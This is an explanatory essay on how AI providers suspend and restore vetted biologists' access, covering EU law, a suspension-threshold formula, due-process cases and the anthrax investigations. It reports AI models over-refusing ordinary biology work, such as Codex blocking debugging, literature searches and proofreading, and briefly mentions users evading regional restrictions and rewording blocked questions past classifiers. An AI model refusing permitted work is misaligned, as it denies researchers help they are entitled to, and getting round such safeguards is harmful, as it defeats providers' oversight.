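| 23 | Online platforms | A warning before suspension for frequently posting manifestly illegal content |

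A suspended virologist would want all four, but may get only the first. A laboratory's chats with a model normally stay private, and a service that distributes nothing to the public is not an online platform. Article 17 is more likely to apply because the provider stores the laboratory's files and past conversations, which arguably makes it a host.

Even Article 17 applies only when the provider considers information the user supplied to be illegal or in breach of its terms. It would cover a suspension over flagged prompts, but not one over a change of job or a government order. Article 23 is narrower still, and the warning it requires has little relevance to a scientist whose work is lawful.

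Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai, its consumer chatbot, fall under the Act. Its overview of May to December 2025 mentions blocking harmful web addresses in search and acting against accounts, but doesn't list the covered features. The complaint figures are in separate templates. The appeal totals in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) cover account bans in general, so they cannot show how many Europeans used Article 20.

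On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by Slaughter and May, gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the new duties as risk assessment, risk reduction, audits, data access and transparency reporting. None of these duties gives a locked-out user a right of appeal. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. The designation therefore does little for a laboratory that uses GPT-Rosalind to plan experiments.

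Where the complaint rules do apply, they have worked unevenly. Arimont (2026), in *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, cites tests of large platforms by HateAid, a German group that opposes online abuse, in which about 24% of internal complaints succeeded in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. HateAid was reporting illegal content, so its results may not apply to suspended users.

Outside review is also slow to reach people. According to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025. It found more than 3,300 of them within its scope and decided about 1,500. The centre complained that platforms, especially YouTube, did not cooperate enough. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data. That objection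 would be stronger coming from an AI provider if the file contained a virologist's questions about a dangerous pathogen.

### The Platform-to-Business Regulation

An older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, has better rules on suspension. Article 4 requires a covered service to give a business written reasons before or when a suspension takes effect. Ending the whole service normally requires 30 days' notice, with exceptions for repeated breaches and for legal duties to act faster. The business can clarify the facts through the internal complaint process in Article 11. If the service reverses its decision, it must reinstate the business without undue delay.

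The regulation is still in force, but it almost certainly doesn't protect the virologist. It covers services that connect businesses with consumers. Letslaw's *Digital Omnibus Regulation*, a law firm's guide, identifies those businesses as sellers, partners and suppliers. A laboratory that asks a model about vaccine candidates is not selling anything through it. A developer who offers consumers an app through a chatbot's store would have a better argument for protection.

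The regulation's future is also uncertain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing most of it in the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Commission considered much of the regulation redundant after the DSA. In April 2026 a working note for member states, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026), proposed amending the regulation instead. The two proposals hardly differ on suspensions and complaints, since both would keep Articles 4 and 11 until the end of 2032. The Council presidency kept its compromise in a June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026).

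Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They must still settle the text with the European Parliament. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the camps in Parliament were far apart two weeks before the member states' agreement.

### Automated decisions, and the Uber and Ola rulings

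The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is probably the virologist's best European argument, because it does not depend on whether the provider is a host or a platform. Article 22 protects people from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the provider relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

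The contract exception may not apply to a vetted programme. It requires a contract between the provider and the individual, and in its biology programme OpenAI contracts with the university. OpenAI might argue that it only handles data on the university's behalf, but that would be hard to maintain once it decides to lock a researcher out for its own safety reasons.

The closest court cases come from ride-hailing. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims that Uber and Ola drivers had brought with support from a British drivers' union. Uber had deactivated drivers for alleged fraud after its software flagged them. It argued that employees had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, finding that the human involvement was little more than a symbolic act and that Uber had not shown that its reviewers had any real influence on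 the outcome.

The Ola ruling was mainly about automated scoring and pay deductions. Ola's system gave drivers a fraud probability score and could reduce their earnings, and the court held that drivers had a right to know how such decisions worked. Ola and Uber both objected that explanations would expose trade secrets or help fraudsters. The court ruled that these concerns did not justify withholding the explanation altogether. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply in two drivers' cases.

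Much of this applies to AI access. If an employee quickly approves a classifier's flag, the decision could still count as solely automated. A refusal about a minute after a detailed appeal, like the one a ChatGPT user reported in 2026, would be hard to defend as human review. An AI company's fear of teaching attackers to avoid its classifiers resembles Uber's fear about fraud, although the potential harm from a pathogen is greater. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. That procedure could also suit biosecurity.

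The weak point is the size of the effect. A driver whose account is deactivated loses income immediately, while a virologist who loses access to a model still has a salary and can use a weaker one. European regulators' guidance is to consider how much a decision affects a person's circumstances and choices, and whether the impact is prolonged or permanent. A two-day suspension probably doesn't qualify. A revocation that ends a funded project might, but no court appears to have ruled on this for an AI model.

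Article 22 looks likely to survive the Digital Omnibus. The Council of the EU's April note kept the article's ban, with limited exceptions, and would add that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 goes further by permitting more automated decisions, but it keeps the right to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

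### Who owes what to the researcher

| Researcher's location | The provider | The US government, if it orders or jointly makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Good faith under the contract, usually owed to the institution; no general duty to give reasons or hear an appeal | Due process, if the researcher lost a protected interest |
| European Union | Under the GDPR, human review and a chance to contest a significant, solely automated decision; under the DSA, reasons if the service counts as a host, and a complaint route if it is a platform | No US constitutional duty to a foreign citizen abroad |
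| Elsewhere | Whatever the contract and local law provide; in Britain, safeguards for significant automated decisions and, in some contracts, a rational decision on the facts | No US constitutional duty to a foreign citizen abroad |

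## How sure to be before cutting a researcher off

The law rarely tells a private provider how sure it must be before it withdraws a researcher's access, so the provider has to choose its own standard of proof. It can err by stopping a legitimate virologist's work or by leaving a dangerous user connected. The right standard depends on how likely each error is and how much damage it would do.

### A rule for suspension

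Suppose a classifier has flagged a user. Let *p* be the chance that the user is dangerous, meaning that their access could contribute to serious harm, whatever they intend. Let *L* be the expected harm from each day a dangerous user keeps access, and *C* the harm from each day a legitimate user is locked out.

Leaving the user connected for a day has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, and suspending the user has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. The provider should suspend when the first is larger, which is the same as saying:

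*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If both errors are equally harmful, the provider should wait until the user is more likely than not to be dangerous before suspending access. This threshold falls quickly as *L* grows.

| *L* compared with *C* | Suspend when *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |
| 999 times as large | 0.1% |

US judges face a similar choice when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side until the court can decide the case. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, Posner (1986) had to decide whether a distributor should keep its contract while it sued the supplier that had ended it. He compared the harm of wrongly refusing the injunction with the harm of wrongly granting it, each multiplied by the probability of that error. Judge Swygert dissented, warning that the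 formula would tempt lawyers to dress up their arguments in numbers. His warning applies to providers too, since *p*, *L* and *C* are all estimates.

### Why most flagged users are innocent

A hypothetical provider has 10,000 vetted users, of whom 5 are dangerous. Each month its detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and 1% of the legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
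| Dangerous | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Legitimate | 100 | 9,895 | 9,995 |

About 4 in 100 flagged users are dangerous, even though the detector looks accurate, because legitimate users outnumber dangerous ones by about 2,000 to 1. Under the rule, the provider should still suspend every flagged user if *L* is more than about 22 times *C*. That ratio is plausible for a virologist's access to a model that could help someone build a weapon. A provider can therefore be right to suspend a user it believes is probably innocent, as long as it doesn't treat the suspension as a finding of guilt.

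The monthly figure also understates how many scientists would eventually be affected. If the false flags fell at random, about 11% of legitimate users, or more than 1,100 people, would receive at least one in a year. In practice, the same virologists would probably trigger the detector repeatedly.

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the same problem in screening government employees for spies. The number of errors depends on the test's accuracy, the score that counts as a fail, and how common spies are. In the council's best-known example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. A polygraph set to catch 8 of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent employees. Requiring stronger signs of deception before failing someone would reduce the false alarms to about 40, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

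A second check can help more than moving the classifier's cut-off. Suppose a human reviewer spends an hour on each flag, correctly clears 90% of the legitimate users, and wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. About 14 users would remain under suspicion, and 29% of them would be dangerous. This assumes the reviewer and the classifier make unrelated mistakes. A reviewer who reacts to the same alarming words as the classifier adds much less.

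### How far a guess about *L* can carry the rule

The weakest part of the rule is *L*, because it multiplies an enormous loss by a tiny probability that nobody can measure, so it can take almost any value. For example, if each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would be a loss of $100 trillion. *L* is then $100,000 if one day of access for a dangerous user raises the chance of that pandemic by one in a billion, and $100 million if it raises the chance by one in a million.

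If *C* is $1,000, the first estimate gives a threshold of about 1%, and the second gives 0.001%. In the example, 0.05% of vetted users are dangerous before the detector flags anyone, so under the second estimate the provider would have to suspend all 10,000 users immediately.

A provider that keeps its programme open has in effect rejected that estimate. Under the same rule, the programme is worth running only if *L* is at most about 2,000 times *C*. Any ratio of *L* to *C* between 22 and 2,000 justifies both running the programme and suspending everyone the detector flags. The provider needs only a rough value for *L*, but it needs to use the same one when it admits researchers and when it suspends them.

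### What a lost day costs a biologist

*C* is easier to estimate, though nobody seems to have measured it for vetted users. A suspended virologist who keeps an ordinary account faces the same blocks as unvetted biologists, so those biologists' complaints give some idea of *C*.

In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biomedical researcher with an August deadline says a biology warning stopped OpenAI's Codex after they left it working overnight. The researcher asked for whatever part of the answer OpenAI would allow and got the same warning again. A virologist in Taiwan describes a block on a basic question about acidity in infected cells, and a PhD student in immunology in the United States reports being limited in half of their work. Another user couldn't get a finished manuscript proofread.

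The harm extends to work that involves no laboratory technique. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab reports getting the same warning when debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results.

People who post complaints are not a representative sample, and some of these blocks may have been temporary faults.

Some researchers also have no other way to get vetted access. The Taiwanese virologist pays for a personal account because the university has no budget for an institutional one, and OpenAI's biology programme admits only organisations. The researcher with the August deadline worried about scientists in Brazil, who already have less access to computing, software and laboratory materials. If a provider suspends a small university's whole account, its scientists may not be able to afford a replacement.

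The rule treats every day of suspension as equally harmful, which is unrealistic. A suspension over a quiet weekend may do a laboratory no harm, while one on the night before a grant deadline could cost it a year's funding. After several weeks the laboratory may have switched to another model, so each further day does less harm, but by then it may have abandoned the original project.

*C* can also include harm to the public. If a mistaken suspension delayed the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations' work on an Ebola vaccine, people could die. A provider that counts possible deaths only in *L* will suspend too readily.

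### Why revocation can wait

While a suspension holds, a dangerous user can't do harm through that access, so *L* falls to zero or close to it. The harm from each further day of investigation is then only (1 − *p*) × *C*, and legitimate researchers bear it. In the example, the hundred wrongly flagged scientists together lose a hundred days of access for each day of delay.

The danger of delay can therefore justify an immediate suspension, but not a hasty revocation. The provider should still review cases quickly, for the sake of the researchers who did nothing wrong. It could start with the easiest cases to clear, such as those in which the flagged request matches the laboratory's approved project.

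One objection is that if *L* is large enough to justify suspension at 4%, it might also seem to justify revocation at 4%, because restoring a dangerous user's access would bring the risk back. Applied mechanically, the rule would then expel about 96 innocent researchers for every 4 dangerous ones.

There are two reasons against doing that. An investigation should change *p* in most cases, because the provider can compare the requests with the approved research and ask the laboratory to explain them. The provider can also restore access with fewer permitted topics and closer monitoring, which removes much of the danger and lets most of the work continue. It should therefore revoke access for misconduct only if it finds that the misconduct probably happened. If serious doubt remains after a proper investigation, restricting access usually makes more sense.

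### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

This rule resembles the balancing test that American courts use for due process, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports and wrote to him that his disability appeared to have ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency ended his benefits anyway. He sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before they were cut off. The Court ruled against him 6–2.

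Its three factors match the decision rule fairly well.

| Factor in the case | Counterpart in the rule | Question for the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | *C*, and the number of days | What does the laboratory lose, and can it recover the loss later? |
| The risk of a wrongful loss, and the probable value of extra safeguards | 1 − *p*, and how much another check would change *p* | How many flagged users are legitimate, and would a human reviewer find them? |
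| The government's interest, including the burden of extra procedure | *L*, plus the cost of reviewers' time | What could happen during the review, and what would the review cost? |

The second factor accounts for the value of checking further before acting, which the rule leaves out. If an hour's review would clear 90 of the 100 wrongly flagged scientists, the provider should usually do it before suspending anyone. If the review would take a week and *L* is large, the provider should suspend first.

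Some of the Court's reasons for refusing Eldridge a prior hearing apply less well to a virologist. Eldridge's case depended mainly on medical reports, which doctors could supply in writing. The Court contrasted this with welfare cases, where officials often have to judge whether a person is telling the truth. A dispute about why a virologist asked a question is closer to a welfare case, so the provider may learn more from a conversation than from a form.

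Eldridge would also have received full back payments if he had won. A provider can extend a laboratory's subscription, but it can't undo a missed deadline. The Court treated how long a wrongful loss might last as an important factor, and accepted that a benefits appeal took more than a year. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that after Eldridge's benefits stopped, his family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and he, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

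However, a pathogen is far more dangerous than an overpaid benefit, which supports acting faster against a virologist. But the agency gave Eldridge its reasons, a summary of its evidence and a chance to reply before it stopped his payments. OpenAI does not promise a suspended laboratory any of these in its addendum.

The parties also disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. The reversal rates they cited ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. Anthropic's overturn rate similarly depends on whether it is measured against all bans or only appeals. The Court considered the figures relevant but not decisive. It also held that procedures should be designed for typical cases, not rare exceptions. For a provider using the detector in the example, the typical case is a legitimate scientist who has been flagged.

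### Hatfill and Ivins

The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States, shows the risk of both kinds of error. Investigators wrongly suspected one scientist for years, while the man they eventually blamed kept his access to dangerous pathogens.

From 1997 to 1999, Steven Hatfill worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, where he had access to the strain of anthrax used in the letters. According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), eight people gave his name to the FBI in the first four months. He had boasted about his knowledge of anthrax weapons and commissioned a report on attacks by post. Two days before each mailing, he had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax.

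Each suspicious-looking fact also had a more ordinary explanation. Biodefence specialists commonly prepared attack scenarios for training, and Hatfill had a persistent infection that partly explained the antibiotics. Evidence raises *p* only if it is more common among dangerous people than among innocent people in the same job. A provider should therefore compare a virologist's questions with those of other virologists, because almost any virologist looks alarming beside the general public.

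On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department directed Louisiana State University to stop using Hatfill in programmes the department funded (Daniels, *Statement of Deborah Daniels, Assistant Attorney General*, 2002). The university put him on paid leave the next day. A month later it fired him, and its chancellor said it was "making no judgment" about his guilt or innocence (UPI, *Anthrax 'person of interest' fired*, 2002).

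The paid leave was a reasonable precaution. It took Hatfill out of sensitive work while he kept his salary, and the university could have ended it as soon as investigators cleared him. The dismissal did him lasting harm and is hard to justify as a safety measure, because he was already on leave.

By 2007 genetic analysis had traced the anthrax to a single flask, and investigators had established that Hatfill never had access to the area where the laboratory kept it. The Justice Department formally exonerated him in August 2008, six years after labelling him a "person of interest" (The New York Times, *Scientist Officially Exonerated in Anthrax Attacks*, 2008). Laboratory access records helped to clear him, and an AI provider's logs could do the same for a virologist if the provider keeps them and examines them early.

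Hatfill had sued over leaks about the investigation. Roehrkasse (2008), in *Statement of Brian Roehrkasse, Director of Public Affairs*, announced that the government had settled for $2.825 million and an annuity of $150,000 a year, without admitting liability. ABA Journal's *Scientist to Get $5.8M Settlement from DOJ in Anthrax Case* put the total at $5.8 million over 20 years. Most researchers who lose access to an AI model will suffer far less, but publicity can make even a short suspension very damaging.

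The flask belonged to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at Fort Detrick. The Justice Department concluded that he alone had sent the letters. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. A National Academies review in 2011 found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

If the department was right about Ivins, the Army left a murderer with access to anthrax for six years after the attacks. In the months after the attacks, Ivins tested his workplace for anthrax without authorisation, found contamination in his own area, cleaned it and did not report it. The Army withdrew his access to the strain only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his home. It suspended his access to all laboratories the following March, after he failed to report an accident immediately.

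A court-ordered panel later concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history should have kept him away from anthrax. The Associated Press's *Panel* reports that he had left this history off his annual medical forms. Background investigators missed the clues he did give, and colleagues who saw him deteriorate in his last months at work did not report it. KUNC's *Army Could Have Prevented Anthrax Attacks* (2011) reports that the panel believed officials could have prevented the attacks.

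That conclusion benefits from hindsight. The panel already knew whom the FBI blamed, and it had medical records that a court unsealed after his death. Most people with a psychiatric history never harm anyone, so a rule excluding all of them would produce many false positives and encourage scientists to hide their treatment. The unreported clean-up was a better warning sign, because it broke a laboratory safety rule and few innocent colleagues would have done the same.

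The Christian Science Monitor's *How did anthrax suspect Ivins keep security clearance?* (2008) suggested that the FBI may also have left Ivins's access alone to avoid alerting him with a formal review. A provider that secretly watches a suspicious account makes the same trade-off, accepting the risk *L* for every day it watches.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how uncertain a provider can remain even after a long investigation. Of its five cases of potentially weapons-related research, two involved funding applications for virus research and a third involved experiments on bird flu. The other two were about venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that any of them intended harm.

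Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the five cases. All the cases involved users who had evaded its regional restrictions or hidden their identities, and some had obscured the purpose of their work. None used Mythos or had vetted access.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, described them as examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, was more cautious about the first virus case. He told Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. The research worried Anthropic partly because a military institute was going to carry it out. Klein's position fits the published evidence better and is still enough to justify stopping access.

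A researcher's good intentions don't show that the work is safe either. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. So *p* has to measure danger, not guilt. A provider can reasonably stop a sincere scientist's work on a weapons programme, but it shouldn't record that scientist as a would-be attacker.

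Evasion is much easier to prove than intent, and it breaks the provider's terms whatever the research is for. But it is weak evidence of a weapons plot, because an ordinary biologist in a country where Anthropic offers no service also has to evade the restrictions to use Claude. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. When a provider bans someone for evasion, it should give that as the reason, so that a later employer or provider doesn't mistake the ban for a finding about weapons.

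The first virus case also weakens an assumption in the decision rule, that suspension ends the danger. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator of the service behind them was back within days, and later sent biology requests that Claude would refuse to other companies' models. If withdrawal removes only a share *s* of the harm, the threshold becomes:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *s* × *L*)

If *s* is one half, the provider in the earlier example should suspend flagged users only if *L* is at least 44 times *C*, instead of 22. Suspension still harms honest users just as much, because they don't return under a false name. In a vetted programme, identity checks make it harder to come back, and other companies' open models may be weaker, so *s* is probably higher. But a provider that cites catastrophic risk should count only the harm its own model would add.

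### When errors fall on the same people

In the example, every legitimate user had a 1% chance of a false flag. Suppose instead that 1,000 of the users work on viruses at institutions the provider knows little about, and the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. There are still about 100 false flags, but these researchers, a tenth of the users, now get more than half of them.

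The anthrax investigation shows how this can happen. The Justice Department listed 18 people as examples of those it had examined and cleared, and described five of them as foreign or foreign-born. One had attracted attention partly because of an anonymous letter alleging anti-American views. Another had published articles that later turned up in an al-Qaeda training camp, though scientists have little control over who obtains their published work.

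Country and institution can still be relevant. A plan to make a virus more harmful is more worrying at a military institute than at a children's hospital, and Anthropic had reason to take that into account. But if a provider examined a laboratory's country and affiliation before granting vetted access, it has already included those facts in its starting estimate of *p*. They should raise that estimate again only if something about them has changed or the flagged requests give them new significance.

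## Suspending first: grounds, scope and time limits

A provider that suspends researchers on weak suspicion will mostly suspend innocent ones, so it needs to limit the scope and length of suspensions. US regulators have worked with such limits for decades. Several regulators can stop a person's work before hearing their side, though usually on stronger evidence than a classifier's flag.

### Drug registrations and imminent danger

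Anyone in the United States who makes, distributes or dispenses controlled substances, such as opioids, needs a registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA ordinarily begins a revocation by serving an order to show cause, which explains the grounds and gives the registrant at least 30 days before they must appear. The registrant can propose a plan to correct the problem, and the agency must consider whether the plan justifies dropping or deferring the case.

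The same statute, the U.S. Code's *Denial, revocation, or suspension of registration*, also allows emergency suspension. The DEA may suspend a registration when it opens a case if it finds an "imminent danger to the public health or safety". Such a danger exists when the registrant has failed in a legal duty, such as guarding drugs against diversion to illegal use, and that failure creates a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat that death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse will occur without immediate suspension.

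The test is strict, but the suspension has no fixed end. It lasts until the proceedings and any court review finish, unless the DEA withdraws it or a court dissolves it first. A suspended pharmacy can ask for an earlier hearing, and the agency must set one as early as reasonably possible. Once the hearing record is complete, eCFR's *Final order* requires a decision only "as soon as practicable". A pharmacy that doesn't request a hearing in time may lose its chance, because the DEA's *Default Provisions for Hearing Proceedings Relating to the Revocation, Suspension, or Denial* lets the agency hold it in default.

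AI access needs nearly the reverse of this combination, with a lower threshold for suspension and a set end date. A provider can rarely show that one alarming query creates an immediate threat of death, and if it waits until it can, it may act too late. It also doesn't have to hold anything like a trial, so it has little excuse for leaving the end date open.

### Export bans that expire after 180 days

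The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, can ask the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement for a temporary denial order. The order bars a person or company from dealing in US exports, and the Assistant Secretary can issue it without first hearing from the target. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the bureau must show that the order is necessary in the public interest to prevent an imminent violation. A violation counts as imminent if it is about to happen or is simply likely, for example because earlier violations were deliberate or covert rather than technical or negligent.

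Commerce's test for suspension is looser than the DEA's, but its orders are subject to stricter limits. The order is public, and it must define the violation and explain why there was no hearing first. It lasts at most 180 days. The bureau must request any renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the target can oppose the renewal and demand a hearing on whether the order is still needed. The target can also appeal at any time, but the order stays in force during the appeal. An administrative law judge has 10 working days to recommend an outcome, and the Under Secretary then has five more to decide, so an appeal should take about three weeks.

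A suspension with an expiry date can still last for years if it is renewed. In March 2008, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security imposed a 180-day temporary denial order on Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, after evidence that it had helped bring three Boeing 747s into Iran without US permission. The bureau renewed the order again in October 2025, after more than 30 earlier renewals (Federal Register, 2025). The bureau's *Amendment of Temporary Denial Order Provisions To Allow for Extended Renewals* (2023) allows renewals of up to a year where the apparent violations are repeated or continuous.

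Mahan is an extreme case. It kept flying the aircraft, and its chairman told a British court in 2010 that it would pay damages if necessary rather than ground them. Other parties were released from the order much sooner. Commerce named the British Balli Group in the original order but left it out of the September 2009 renewal. Officials had to justify a suspension again to extend it, and it lapsed for any party they left out of the request. A suspended virologist would also benefit if the suspension expired unless officials justified renewing it.

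### Three suspensions before the Supreme Court

Three Supreme Court cases explain when a government may suspend someone before a hearing. They don't bind private providers, but providers face the same problem.

In June 1976 a harness racehorse called Be Alert finished second in New York, and a urine test found a drug in its system. State rules presumed that the trainer, John Barchi, had drugged the horse or failed to protect it, unless evidence showed otherwise. Barchi said he was innocent, and two lie-detector tests supported him, but officials suspended his licence for 15 days.

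In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state could suspend Barchi before a hearing because it had probable cause, or reasonable grounds, to believe that someone had drugged the horse and that he was at least negligent. An expert's report was enough at that stage, even untested. But state law set no date for the hearing and gave officials 30 days after it to decide. Barchi could easily have served the full 15 days before the state had to prove anything, so the Court held his suspension unconstitutional. It saw little or no public interest in delay once he was suspended.

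The Supreme Court upheld a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). Regulators had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements to them and to the bank. The law gave him a hearing within 30 days of his request and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The Court considered the harm the delay did to him, the government's reasons for it, and the likelihood that the suspension was a mistake. The indictment counted heavily because an independent body had already found probable cause, and because the accusation had damaged his reputation before the suspension did. The Court also thought a suspended banker had an interest in avoiding a hasty decision, since regulators in doubt might leave the suspension in place.

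In August 1992, Pennsylvania police arrested Richard Homar, a university police officer, in a drug raid and charged him with a felony. The university suspended him without pay the same day. In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the arrest and charge were sufficient grounds to suspend him without hearing him first. But the charges were dropped six days after the arrest, and the university did not hear Homar's side until 18 September. The Court sent the question of whether it had waited too long back to the appeal court, noting that the risk of error had risen substantially once the charges were dropped.

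A classifier's flag is weaker evidence than any of these grounds. A grand jury indicted the banker, the police charged Homar, and a chemical test found a drug in Barchi's horse. A flag comes from the provider's own system and indicates only that a request resembles dangerous ones. In the earlier example, about 4 in 100 flagged users were dangerous, which is far below probable cause. The size of the danger may still justify suspending flagged users, but a provider that acts on much weaker evidence should accept a much shorter deadline than the banker's 90 days.

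Homar's case also suggests that the review deadline should change when new evidence arrives. If the university confirms that the virologist's flagged queries belonged to the approved project, the provider should reconsider the suspension that day rather than wait for the next scheduled review.

### Which alerts justify an instant stop

Commerce's distinction between deliberate or covert conduct and carelessness is a useful starting point. A provider also needs to ask whether the model's next answer could do serious harm and whether a narrower limit would prevent it.

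| What the provider sees | First step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged request that fits the approved project | A reviewer checks it and access continues | The provider could have expected such requests when it approved the project |
| Several requests outside the project, with no sign of concealment | Restriction: block that topic and ask about it | The rest of the work carries no new risk |
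| Requests for help making a pathogen more harmful, unrelated to the project | Suspension of vetted access | One more answer could matter |
| Signs that a thief is using the login | Suspension of the whole login | A thief should not see the files either |
| Evidence of a false identity, or deliberate attempts to get round the safeguards | Suspension of vetted access | The provider can no longer rely on its vetting |
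| A researcher has moved to another institution | End that person's access under the old grant | The laboratory's other members still qualify |
| An out-of-date form | A deadline for correcting it | Nothing suggests danger |

Restriction, suspension and revocation are increasingly severe, but a provider need not apply them in order. If a virologist's login is stolen, the provider suspends access without restricting it first. The theft should never lead to revocation, because the virologist can return once the login is secure. If a virologist whose access is already restricted rewords blocked questions to get them past the classifier, the provider has grounds to suspend. Revoking suspended access requires more than the original alert, and the provider should first hear the virologist's answer.

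Providers should also be able to ease restrictions in stages. If half of the suspicious requests turn out to be routine, the provider can restore access to everything except the topic still in dispute. Otherwise a reviewer who is fairly but not completely confident about the virologist has to choose between full access and none, and will probably choose none.

### Who orders a suspension and who confirms it

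At Commerce, investigators request the order, a senior official signs it, and someone else hears the appeal. Under another US law, even fewer people can issue an emergency order to stop the sale of a drug. According to PolicyRisk, only the Secretary, the head of the government's drug evaluation centre or a more senior official can do so, and an informal hearing must follow within 10 days.

Seniority discourages rash orders, but it takes time, and a provider may have to act at three in the morning. It could solve this by letting a junior employee start a suspension while only a senior one can prolong it. For example:

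- An automated system may suspend access for up to 24 hours, during which an employee on call must confirm or lift the suspension.
- Within three working days, a second reviewer who understands the biology looks at the case afresh.
- Keeping the suspension beyond day 14 requires a senior manager's signature and written reasons.

No regulator has set time limits like these for AI access, so a provider should adjust them as it learns how long its reviews take. The second reviewer matters more than the exact number of days. Whoever suspended the virologist has a reason to defend the decision, and a safety employee without training in virology may be alarmed by the same words the classifier flagged.

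### One person, a laboratory or a whole institution

A suspension can be very broad in scope. In Anthropic's cybersecurity scheme, for example, exceeding the seat limit stops every workspace a company has. The limit is 75 users in the middle tier and 25 in the highest, and every administrator counts towards it. A middle-tier company with 75 users could therefore interrupt all of their work by appointing one more administrator, even if none of them had done anything wrong.

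An administrator can fix this quickly, but Anthropic could avoid the interruption by refusing to activate the 76th seat. The broad version would be especially harsh at a university, because the virologist whose work stops may have no authority to remove anyone.

Sometimes the scope is broad because the provider cannot tell its users apart. Techzine gave this as the reason the June 2026 order about foreign nationals cut off all of Anthropic's users. Likewise, if six people in a laboratory share a login, the provider can't suspend one of them without suspending the other five. Separate logins therefore protect innocent colleagues as well as improving security.

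The Commerce Department has a useful rule for extending an order beyond its original target. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), it can add people connected to the target by ownership, control, affiliation or similar ties to prevent evasion. These people can't contest the original order, but they can appeal on the grounds that they aren't related to the target or that adding them isn't justified to prevent evasion.

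An AI provider could likewise begin by suspending only the virologist. It would extend the suspension to the laboratory only if colleagues were likely to pass on the model's answers, or if the logs showed several people making the same requests. It would suspend the institution only if the institution had contributed to the problem, for instance by ignoring a report of misuse. A colleague who loses access because the suspension was extended should be able to ask for it back without having to defend the virologist.

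If the whole laboratory is working on something dangerous, suspending only one member warns the others. If the provider has specific evidence of this, it should suspend all the members together, then restore access for anyone the evidence doesn't implicate.

### What the virologist can still use

Providers already separate vetted access from ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* says that a subscription does not include access to that model, and Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* states that a programme applies only to the workspaces an administrator chooses. Either company should therefore be able to withdraw vetted access without affecting the rest of the account. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* similarly allows some scientists who lose access to the highest-risk group of dangerous pathogens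 to keep working with others.

A suspended virologist could still use a general model to debug code or draft a grant report. The provider should block ordinary use only if somebody has stolen the login or the ordinary account is part of the suspected misuse.

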